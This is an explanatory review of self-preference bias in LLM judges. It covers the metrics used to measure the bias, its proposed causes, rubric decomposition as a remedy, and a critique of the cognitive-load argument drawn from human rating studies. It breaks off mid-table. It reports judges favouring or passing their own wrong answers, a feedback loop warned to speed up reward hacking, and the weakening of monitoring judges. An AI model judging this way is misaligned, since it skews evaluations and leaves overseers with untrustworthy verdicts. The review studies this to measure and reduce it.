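# Multi-Dimensional Rubrics as a Remedy for Bias in AI Judges, and the Cognitive-Load Argument for Them

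## AI judges, self-preference and the proposed remedy

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use LLMs to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Researchers and developers also use them as judges, giving them a question with one or more answers, often from other models, and asking how good the answers are. An LLM judge usually stands in for a human rater, mainly to save time and money. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges score 2,000 answers for $77.81, and estimated that three human raters per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

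AI judges' verdicts help evaluate and train models. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use them to mark open-ended answers, which have no answer key, and leaderboards rank models by how many comparisons they win. Developers also collect verdicts as preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. A reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and use the judge's verdict as the reward.

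### How a judge gives its verdict

One question from Yang and colleagues' test set shows the common formats. A user asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests tying a plastic bag of white vinegar over the showerhead, letting it soak (overnight works well) and then running hot water. It adds a short caution about the finish. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking suggests the same bag of vinegar for an hour or two, or overnight, with an optional toothbrush scrub.

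In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and names the better one, often with a single letter. In direct assessment, it sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave both showerhead answers 9.0 out of 10, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Claude's answer 9.5 and Kimi's 9.75. In criterion-by-criterion judging, the judge marks each requirement in a rubric as met or not met. A rubric for the showerhead might ask whether the answer states a soaking time (both do) and whether it warns about damage to the finish (Claude's does). Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that the rubric format removes two known weaknesses of the other methods, because there is no second answer whose position could matter and no numerical scale to calibrate.

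A holistic judgement is a pairwise verdict or a single score for the whole answer. A judge can also give separate verdicts on dimensions, which are general aspects of quality such as accuracy or clarity. Dimensions are broader than criteria. Accuracy applies to almost any answer, while a criterion such as "states a soaking time" applies to only a few.

The showerhead answers are almost equal in quality. When a judge has to pick a winner between answers this close, even a slight bias towards something irrelevant can decide the result.

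### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, such as the first. Researchers detect it by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with judges from four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and found that the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. For the Gemma judges, the figure was 78.8%. If a judge ignored position and picked a given answer with probability *p* each time, independently, its two verdicts would disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Rates above that can't come from random inconsistency alone, so they show that order affects the judges' choices.

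Length bias is the habit of scoring longer answers higher even where the extra text adds nothing.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer may be right to do so. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example that looks more like bias. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that, as a language model, it cannot see the objects around the user, and then gives its list, while GPT-3.5 just gives a list. Human raters and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Of the eight models that Wataoka and colleagues tested, three tended to underrate their own answers.

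Swapping the order of the answers removes much of the position bias, since a developer can treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. It doesn't reduce self-preference, because a judge can favour its own answer in either position. Self-preference can lead to a wrong ranking on a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models of their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did, even though no judge saw its own answers. They compared this with the top ten of AlpacaEval, where eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models are smaller.

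The error can compound in training. Suppose a developer has a model judge candidate answers and trains the model's successor on the winners. If the judge favours its own habits of writing or reasoning, the successor picks up more of them, and when it becomes the judge, the next round starts with a stronger bias. Scores can then rise from round to round while the answers get no better. Pombal and colleagues warn of this loop and expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better, but they ran no training experiment to check. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, see a similar risk for guardrails and monitoring, where developers also use LLM judges as a substitute for human preferences.

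Using a more capable judge would not obviously remove self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts and then judge one another's answers. DeepSeek-V3, the best judge overall, rated its own answers above the other models' in 73% of comparisons, but they were better in only 66% according to the answer key. The two smallest models underrated their own answers.

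### Why a judge might favour its own answers

Researchers have offered three main explanations for self-preference: the judge recognises its own text, it favours text familiar to it, or it favours answers in its own style. These overlap a good deal, since a model could recognise its text by its style, and that style is also familiar to it.

The recognition account goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, then asked each model, in separate prompts, which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of the other models and of humans with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on this recognition task. Training on 500 examples brought both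 above 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose linearly with recognition across the retrained versions. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers note that this correlation does not by itself prove that recognition causes the preference. In one further check, false author labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one collection but made no clear difference in the other.

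Later work supports the link but suggests that recognition is only part of the cause. Mahbub and Feng looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an answer and preferring it. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, both recognition and self-preference fell. But when they had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's own work, self-preference went back up. Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer whose conclusion it agrees with, which is its own.

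Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges treat program code differently when they recognize it as their own, using code because it can be checked by running it. When judges identified failing code as their own, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as they passed failing code from unrelated models. When they did not identify their own failing code, the ratio was 0.72. Recognition made much less difference on the other two benchmarks, which covered instruction following and medical advice.

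Wataoka and colleagues attribute self-preference to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A mean probability of one quarter, for example, gives a perplexity of 4. Text with low perplexity is therefore text that the model could easily have written itself. In tests on conversations that humans had already judged, four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the humans did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. On this view, a model favours its own text because that text tends to have low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues could not check this explanation on GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference in their tests, because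 they could not obtain its perplexities.

Awuni and colleagues have since found the same pattern between models of the same family. On average, judges gave tokens a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and about 0.25 in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference in a statistical model reduced the weight on belonging to the same family by 61%. The researchers call the figure descriptive because it does not show that familiarity causes the preference. A smaller family effect remained. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that some preference remained even among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, where judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as that of unrelated models.

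The evidence that style contributes to self-preference comes largely from rewriting experiments. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge picked its own answers minus the rate at which a panel of other strong models picked them. When Llama 3.1 8B compared its answers with those of a larger model from the same family, the difference was 18.7 percentage points. It fell to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one common style. Training two different models on the same data also lowered self-preference in both. Mahbub and Feng used a different kind of task in their paraphrasing experiment, which may explain the apparent conflict with their result. Chen and colleagues used open-ended requests, where two good answers can differ in little besides style. Mahbub and Feng's reading questions had one right option, so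 two answers that read alike could still contradict each other. "Style" can also mean different things. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of text similarity did not predict a judge's choices at all, but that measure does not pick out surface features such as lists and formatting.

There may be less self-preference for the three accounts to explain than the early figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues note that a judge that gets a question wrong often finds it hard, and so may judge any answer to it poorly. They took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model, and asked for the verdict again. If the judge favors the replacement just as often, its earlier choices had nothing to do with authorship. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues,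 Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The remaining self-preference varies between judges. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. The stronger Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points more than other models'. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference appeared in their three larger models but not in the two small ones. The bias seems to be real in some judges but smaller than the 2024 papers implied, and it probably has more than one cause.

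### Separate verdicts as a remedy

The proposed remedy is decomposition, which replaces the holistic judgement with verdicts on several dimensions or criteria. In Yang and colleagues' version, the judge compares two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins at least three comparisons wins overall. This is meant to counter the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking trait colours the ratings of separate traits. For example, familiar formatting could tip a holistic verdict by itself, but it should have less influence on a verdict about accuracy alone. Yang and colleagues base the idea on cognitive load, the demand that a task places on a person's limited working memory, and report an average reduction in self-preference of 31.5%. Structured criteria were already spreading for other reasons. Developers wanted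 verdicts they could interpret and feedback more detailed than a single score, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the shift across evaluation and training in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

Decomposition seems better suited to some of the suspected causes than to others. It could plausibly limit how much of the evaluation a stylistic cue affects. It seems less likely to help when the judge and its own answer share a factual error, since the judge may well repeat that error when assessing accuracy alone. The open questions are whether separate verdicts reduce a judge's preference for its own answers over others of equal quality, compared with a holistic verdict on the same answers, and whether the judge remains as good at telling better answers from worse ones.

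## Measuring self-preference separately from answer quality

Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons. The judge may be unbiased if its answers are better in 70% of them, but it is probably biased if they are better in only half. Its choices look the same in both cases, so measuring self-preference requires evidence of quality besides the judge's own opinion.

Without that evidence, average scores can mislead. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the average scores ten recent judges gave their own output and other models' output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The researchers report that the apparent self-preference in these raw gaps disappeared when they controlled for other differences.

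Panickssery and colleagues defined self-preference as a judge rating its own text higher than someone else's when human annotators consider the two equally good. This standard is clear but requires new human ratings for every new set of answers. Later researchers have mostly replaced the annotators with other LLMs, answer keys or programs that check answers.

### Equal-quality pairs

Yang and colleagues look only at pairs of answers that two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score almost the same. Twenty other models each answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. The benchmark judges scored every answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two answers to the same request count as an equal-quality pair if their averages differ by no more than 0.25. The showerhead answers qualify because Claude's averaged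 9.25 and Kimi's averaged 9.375.

Each of the 20 models then judges pairs that include its own answer. It receives every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and replies with a single letter. The probabilistic inclination ratio (PIR) is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer both times.

PIR alone is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the judge sticks to any choice when the order of the answers changes. Yang and colleagues therefore compute a baseline from pairs of answers by two other models. The two answers must be within 0.25 of each other and of the judge's own answer to the same request. The researchers designate one answer in advance, and Null-PIR is the rate at which the judge picks it in both orders. The self-preference score is PIR minus Null-PIR.

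LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It picked its own answer in both orders for 74.1% of 1,311 equal-quality pairs, and the designated answer in both orders for 43.4% of 890 pairs by other models. Its score is therefore 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Resampling the 100 requests gave a 95% interval of 0.259 to 0.350.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. It picked its own answer in both orders only 19.3% of the time, and the designated answer 42.2% of the time. Models from the same developer could differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226, while the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024. Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relation between a model's answer quality and its self-preference score. They also break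 the scores down by type of task, but their two tables contradict each other (Gemma 3 27B's score for text generation is −0.12 in one and 0.117 in the other), so the breakdown can't support any conclusion.

The measurement depends on the paired answers being equal in quality. Yang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.25 because it is the smallest step on the scoring scale. But the two benchmark judges differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, and they came within 0.25 of each other only 48.4% of the time. Averaging their scores reduces the noise, and a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect the comparison, since both judges score both answers. But if the disagreement came from independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, noise alone would give the gap between two averaged scores a standard deviation of about 0.48, almost twice the threshold.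 Many of the "equal" pairs would then differ in quality, and many answers of equal quality would not be paired.

This noise could also push the score in one direction. Suppose a strong model and a weak one each write an answer that gets 8.5. The benchmark judges are more likely to have underrated the strong model's answer and overrated the weak model's. A strong judge might then prefer its own answers in "equal" pairs because they are actually better. Null-PIR would not correct for this, because it comes from pairs without the judge's own answer. The effect can't explain every result, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote high-quality answers and its score was strongly negative.

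Yang and colleagues checked their pairs against human judgement. Three experts sorted 1,000 anonymous answers, ten per request, into groups of equal quality, and a majority vote settled differences. The researchers chose answers with similar benchmark scores. The experts and the 0.25 rule agreed on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. This is moderately reassuring, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs the experts considered equal. If they put most of the answers in the same group, a rule that labelled every pair equal would also do well. The main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 0.75, though a stricter threshold doesn't make the underlying scores more accurate.

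### How order consistency affects the score

The self-preference score combines how strongly a judge favours its own answers with how often its verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. Yang and colleagues do not separate the two, but this can be done with simple algebra.

Let *c* be the share of pairs in which the judge gives an order-consistent verdict, meaning that it picks the same answer both times. Let *s* be the share of those consistent verdicts that go to its own answer. PIR counts the pairs in which the verdict is consistent and also favours the judge's own answer, so

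PIR = *c* × *s*.

For pairs by two other models, the researchers designate an answer without regard to what the judge likes. About half of the consistent verdicts should therefore go to the designated answer. If the judge is as consistent on these pairs as on pairs with its own answer, then

Null-PIR ≈ *c* / 2.

Subtracting gives

self-preference score ≈ *c* × (*s* − ½).

A judge with no preference for itself has *s* = ½ and correctly scores zero. But a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first also scores zero, because it never gives a consistent verdict and so *c* is 0. The score can't go above *c*/2 or below −*c*/2, however strong the preference.

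The formulas can also be used in reverse. Doubling Null-PIR gives an estimate of *c*, and dividing PIR by that estimate gives an estimate of *s*. The last two columns below show these estimates for six of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested.

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Self-preference score | Consistent verdicts (*c*) | Share of these for its own answer (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 | 87% | 85% |
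| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 | 68% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 1% | too few to estimate |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 22% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% | 23% |

Llama 3.2 3B's score is almost no evidence about its bias, even though it ranks as the least biased of the 20 judges, because it gave a consistent verdict in only about 1.4% of pairs. If it had chosen its own answer in every one of those pairs, its score would still have been only about 0.007.

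Consistency matters for the other judges too. LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked their own answers in 85% and 83% of consistent verdicts, so most of the difference between their scores comes from LongCat's greater consistency. Kimi K2 Thinking almost never picked its own answer when it was consistent, yet Claude's score is more than twice as far below zero. Changing the prompt can also alter *c*, so a lower score after an attempt to reduce bias could mean only that the judge has become less consistent.

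As a partial safeguard, Yang and colleagues tested each judge on 100 pairs of answers whose benchmark scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and set aside judges that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. This excluded Llama 3.2 3B and Kimi K2 Thinking, which each scored 51%. Of the 13 judges that passed, six had self-preference scores above 0.08, four had scores below −0.08, and three fell between. GLM-4.5-Air's result is puzzling because it picked the better answer in only 52% of these clear-cut pairs, although its Null-PIR of 0.415 implies that it gave consistent verdicts in about 83% of the close ones.

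Null-PIR is about *c*/2 whatever the judge likes, because the designated answer is no more likely than the other to have the feature the judge prefers. Subtracting it therefore does not remove a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself would have a PIR of 1, a Null-PIR of about 0.5, and a score of 0.5, the highest possible, even though authorship played no part in its choices. Such a judge would still give its own model an unfair advantage, so a high score would be warranted, but it would not show whether the cause was authorship or style.

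### The HSPP ratio

Pombal and colleagues measure self-preference through a judge's mistakes. They take the criteria that a model's answers fail, according to an automatic check or some other reference, and calculate the share that the judge wrongly marks as met, which they call the overestimation rate. The harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP) ratio is the judge's overestimation rate for its own answers divided by its average rate for answers from unrelated models.

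Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures. Its HSPP ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the pass rate for other models' failures accounts for general leniency. A judge that passes 30% of everyone's failures is a poor judge, but its ratio is 1 because it doesn't favour itself.

Pombal and colleagues leave other models from the judge's family out of the comparison group. If the judge also favoured those models, including them would raise the denominator and hide some of the self-preference. The researchers calculate a separate ratio for those models. They also define a version for whole answers, which measures how often the judge gives an answer a win or a tie in comparisons that the answer should lose.

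Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the problem. A strict judge that passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of other models' also has a ratio of 1.5, but that is one extra wrong pass per hundred failures instead of ten. The ratio also leaves out good answers that are wrongly failed, so a judge that was too harsh on its own good answers would get the same ratio as one that marked them correctly. Its main advantage over the self-preference score is that, for tasks such as coding, a program can supply the correct verdict, so researchers don't have to rely on another LLM's opinion of quality.

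### Gold judgements from a panel

Open-ended answers have no such check, so Chen, Wang and colleagues take the win rate that a judge gives its own answers and subtract the win rate that a panel gives them. The panel is GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers call its combined verdict the gold judgement.

In one of their results, whether a model seems to favour itself depends on the baseline. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 70B judged their answers against each other. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and Llama gave them 50.0%, so Qwen seems to favour itself slightly when compared with Llama. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen underrated them by 2.2 percentage points relative to the panel.

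Chen, Wang and colleagues justify the measure with a simple model. Let δ be the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of the rival's, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The measure is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ).

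In this model, the same bias has less effect when one answer is clearly better. If the answers are equally good (δ = 0), a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's probability of picking its own answer from 50% to about 62%. If its own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises that probability only from about 95% to 97%. Bias can therefore add little to how often a strong model picks its own answers. The panel preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to Llama 3.1 70B in 92.4% of comparisons, so QwQ's score could not have exceeded 7.6 points even if it had always voted for itself. It voted for itself 93.0% of the time. Using pairs of equal quality largely avoids this ceiling.

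The method also depends on the panel. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had humans compare 100 pairs of answers, the humans and the panel agreed on 74%. The humans and the panel still gave the stronger model similar overall win rates, 63% and 66%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. The panel may also have its own biases. If it penalized a style that the judge did not, the judge would appear to overrate its own answers in that style.

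In their rewriting experiment, a common style more than halved the score for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered other models' scores too. The score for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, and a humorous style reduced the score for Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 to 5.9. The researchers dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test because it did the rewriting, and they used a text-comparison model to check that the meaning had largely survived. Some bias remained, which may come from the answers' content. The experiment also supports the concern about Null-PIR, since a judge's preference for its own style can look just like a preference for its own authorship.

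*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar idea to rankings of medical answers. It subtracts the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it from the average rank it gets from outside judges. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not by itself make a model appear to favor its own work. As with the panel, though, a difference could reflect an unusual taste that the judge applies to all models' answers.

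### Justified and unjustified self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a strong model's preference for its own answers is correct. The study had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where an answer key or a test program can show which answers are right. Models that did better on the tasks picked their own answers more often (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82) and were also more accurate judges.

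The researchers then looked at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on mathematics problems, it was right 96.6% of the time, which suggests that most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this second rate the harmful self-preference propensity, and Pombal and colleagues later adapted it into their ratio.

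The two figures are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 200 questions, where exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and its own is correct in 190. It picks its own answer in all 190 of those pairs and in 8 of the other 10. Then 96% of the times it picks its own answer (190 of 198), it is right, but it still picks its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. The first figure may matter more for a leaderboard that averages over many questions, but the second is more worrying for a developer who uses the judge to catch a model's mistakes.

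Roytburg and colleagues question whether even the 86% shows a preference for the judge's own work, since those questions may be hard for the judge. Their analysis also shows how plain error can look like bias. Suppose a judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong, regardless of who wrote the answers. If its own answers are better half the time, its errors cancel out and its answers win 50% of comparisons. If they are better only 20% of the time, they win 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%. The judge seems to overrate itself by 18 points, although its errors have nothing to do with authorship.

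This problem affects the panel method in particular. The smallest model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a self-preference score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. They concluded that larger models are less biased. When Roytburg and colleagues ran their control on the same answers, they found that the small model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers 0.2 points more, which is close to what choosing at random would produce. With the control, the relation to size reverses. On general-knowledge questions, the extra probability that Qwen2.5 models gave their own wrong answers rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B version to 19.3 points for the 72B version.

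So the control does not eliminate self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' lay summary describes the headline figure of 89.6% as a share of reported instances, but the paper uses it for the average reduction in the size of the bias. A judge that turned out to favour other models' wrong answers raises that average, because it counts as a reduction of more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-72B on general knowledge, the reduction was 68.9%.

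The control may not match answer quality exactly, because a replacement answer only has to lose to the same rival and could be somewhat better or worse than the judge's answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again with replacements from models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main analysis but less precise. Some of the groups are also small, with only 20 mathematics comparisons for Qwen2.5-72B.

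The disagreement is partly about what should count as self-preference. Suppose a judge's answer to a question is 12 when the correct answer is 15. It will tend to favour any answer of 12, whether its own or another's. Under Roytburg and colleagues' definition this is not self-preference, because authorship makes no difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues would count it as harmful self-preference, because the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one. Their definition better describes the damage to an evaluation, but Roytburg and colleagues' controlled measure is more useful for choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer or disguising its style would not help a judge that is wrong about the question.

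## The cognitive-load argument and the human studies behind it

Yang and colleagues justify separate verdicts with an argument about human judgement. They state it briefly, and it comes to five claims:

1. Weighing many attributes at once puts a heavy demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about.
2. People under that demand fall back on mental shortcuts.
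3. Shortcuts let in bias.
4. Judging one attribute at a time lowers the demand.
5. Judging one attribute at a time therefore reduces bias.

Yang and colleagues extend the cognitive-load argument from people to language models by what they call a "functional analogy", and they rely on their own experiment to support it. But the argument may not hold even for people.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. If the first four claims are true, separate judgements remove whatever bias comes from overload, but a bias with another source could remain. A teacher who marks an essay generously because her nephew wrote it will probably still do so when she has plenty of time and only one question to answer.

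### What cognitive load theory explains

The educational psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) to explain why solving problems is often a poor way to learn. Experts differ from novices mainly in their schemas, which are stored patterns that let a person recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it. A novice without the right schema usually works by means-ends analysis, repeatedly comparing the current state of the problem with the goal and looking for a step that narrows the gap. Keeping the goal, the current state and any intermediate goals in mind leaves little capacity for noticing the pattern, so a student can solve a problem and learn very little from it.

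The theory led to practical advice for teachers. A worked example shows every step of a solution, so the student can study the pattern without searching for the next step. A goal-free geometry problem asks for as many angles as the student can find instead of one particular angle, so the student has no distant goal to keep in mind.

By 1998, cognitive load theory divided load into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, especially the number of elements a learner has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from how a teacher presents the material, as when a diagram is on one page and its labels are on another. Germane load is the effort of building schemas. Good teaching keeps extraneous load low, which leaves more capacity for germane load.

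Yang and colleagues suggest that splitting a judgement reduces extraneous load, but the load looks more like intrinsic load, because a marker who must reach an overall verdict has to weigh qualities such as accuracy and clarity against each other. Splitting lowers this load by changing the task, so that a rule combines the qualities later and the marker doesn't have to weigh them. Germane load has no obvious counterpart, since a judge isn't trying to learn anything.

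Sweller's theory is about learning and problem solving, and his 1988 article does not test whether overloaded raters are more biased. It supports the general idea behind the first claim, that mental capacity is limited and demanding tasks compete for it, and the fourth claim is a reasonable extension of that idea. But researchers in this tradition usually inferred load from the task and from how well people did it, and seldom measured it directly. This makes the theory hard to use as an explanation for better ratings. If the only evidence that separate questions reduce raters' load is that their ratings improve, then explaining the improvement by lower load is circular.

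### The halo effect

The second and third claims need evidence about people rating things. Yang and colleagues hope to prevent the halo effect, a bias psychologists have studied for more than a century.

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, described a study of employees at two large industrial companies. Raters had scored each man on traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The scores for different traits were very highly correlated, and the correlations were all about the same size, even though some of these traits should go together more closely than others. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let this impression influence every score, a bias known as the halo effect. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* later made the absence of a halo effect one of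 its criteria for comparing rating methods.

Thorndike found the halo effect in raters who were already scoring each trait separately, so asking separate questions can't be enough to remove it. His own, stricter remedy, as Science of People's *What Is the Halo Effect* describes it, was for the rater to judge each quality only on the evidence for that quality, without looking at the other ratings.

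One way to enforce this is to use different raters. Wang, Baharav and colleagues, in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, compare two ways of dividing the work in hiring and university admissions. An evaluator can assess everything about a few applicants, or a single attribute, such as the essay, for many applicants. An evaluator who has seen only the essays can't be influenced by the applicants' grades. Researchers who work on AI judges draw on the same literature. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite Thorndike's article and Cooper's 1981 article to explain why their judges mark one criterion at a time.

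It is less clear that overload causes the halo effect. In a later experiment, students watched an instructor who behaved either warmly or coldly and then rated his other attributes. Those who saw the cold version found these attributes more irritating, although they had enough information to judge each one independently. They also said that his attributes had lowered their overall opinion of him, when their overall opinion had lowered their ratings of his attributes. Overload doesn't seem to explain this result. If people don't notice the influence of an overall impression, giving them more time or fewer questions may not help them resist it.

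One experiment tested the second claim more directly than research on learning does. People rated a videotaped performance, and some of them did a competing task while they watched. The task divided their attention but made no significant difference to the accuracy of their ratings, and there was little sign that the distracted raters relied more on their preconceptions. This is not what the argument predicts, though one null result doesn't show that load is harmless.

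The halo effect is also hard to measure. Ratings of two traits can be correlated because a general impression colours both (illusory halo) or because the traits really go together (true halo). A lecturer who prepares well will probably be both clearer and more accurate than one who doesn't, and a good rater's scores should reflect this. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, concludes that all the major elements of the traditional view of halo are "either wrong or problematic". It recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because these measures mix the true and illusory kinds. An earlier review of more than 20 articles, *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), found inconsistent definitions and measures of rating errors.

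A fall in the correlation between dimensions is therefore weak evidence that a new rating form works. Raters may have become better at telling the dimensions apart, or they may be missing a real connection between them. Random ratings also produce correlations close to zero.

### Comparing split and holistic judgements

The idea of splitting judgements to make them easier is older than cognitive load theory. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the spirit of decision analysis as "divide and conquer", which meant breaking a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking clearly about each, and combining the answers. By 1977, researchers in that field were describing such decomposition as a response to cognitive overload.

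Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested the idea on 151 students. Half estimated quantities directly. The other half answered smaller questions, and the researchers calculated each quantity from their answers. One quantity was the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970, which was 51 million. For this, the other half estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of the film that was colour.

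The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate ten times too high or too low scores 10. They compared direct and split estimates 13 times, using five questions and three groups of students. The median error was smaller for the split estimates in 11 comparisons, the same in one and very slightly larger in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. When students estimated American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split estimates. Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which were already close without it.

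Armstrong and his co-authors expected splitting to help for three reasons: people would consider more factors, errors in different parts would tend to cancel out, and a computer would combine the parts better than people could in their heads. Only the last is much like the cognitive-load argument. The number of parts also poorly explains where splitting helped. The dropout question and a question about postcards sent to a radio contest both had four parts, but in the second group of students, splitting reduced the median error ratio from 5.4 to 2.3 for dropouts and from 831.3 to 147.8 for postcards. The researchers attributed the larger gains to how little the students knew.

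Later work by one of the same researchers found that splitting could also make estimates worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities. They expected splitting to help with very large, unfamiliar numbers. The table shows the geometric mean of the error ratios for each quantity.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
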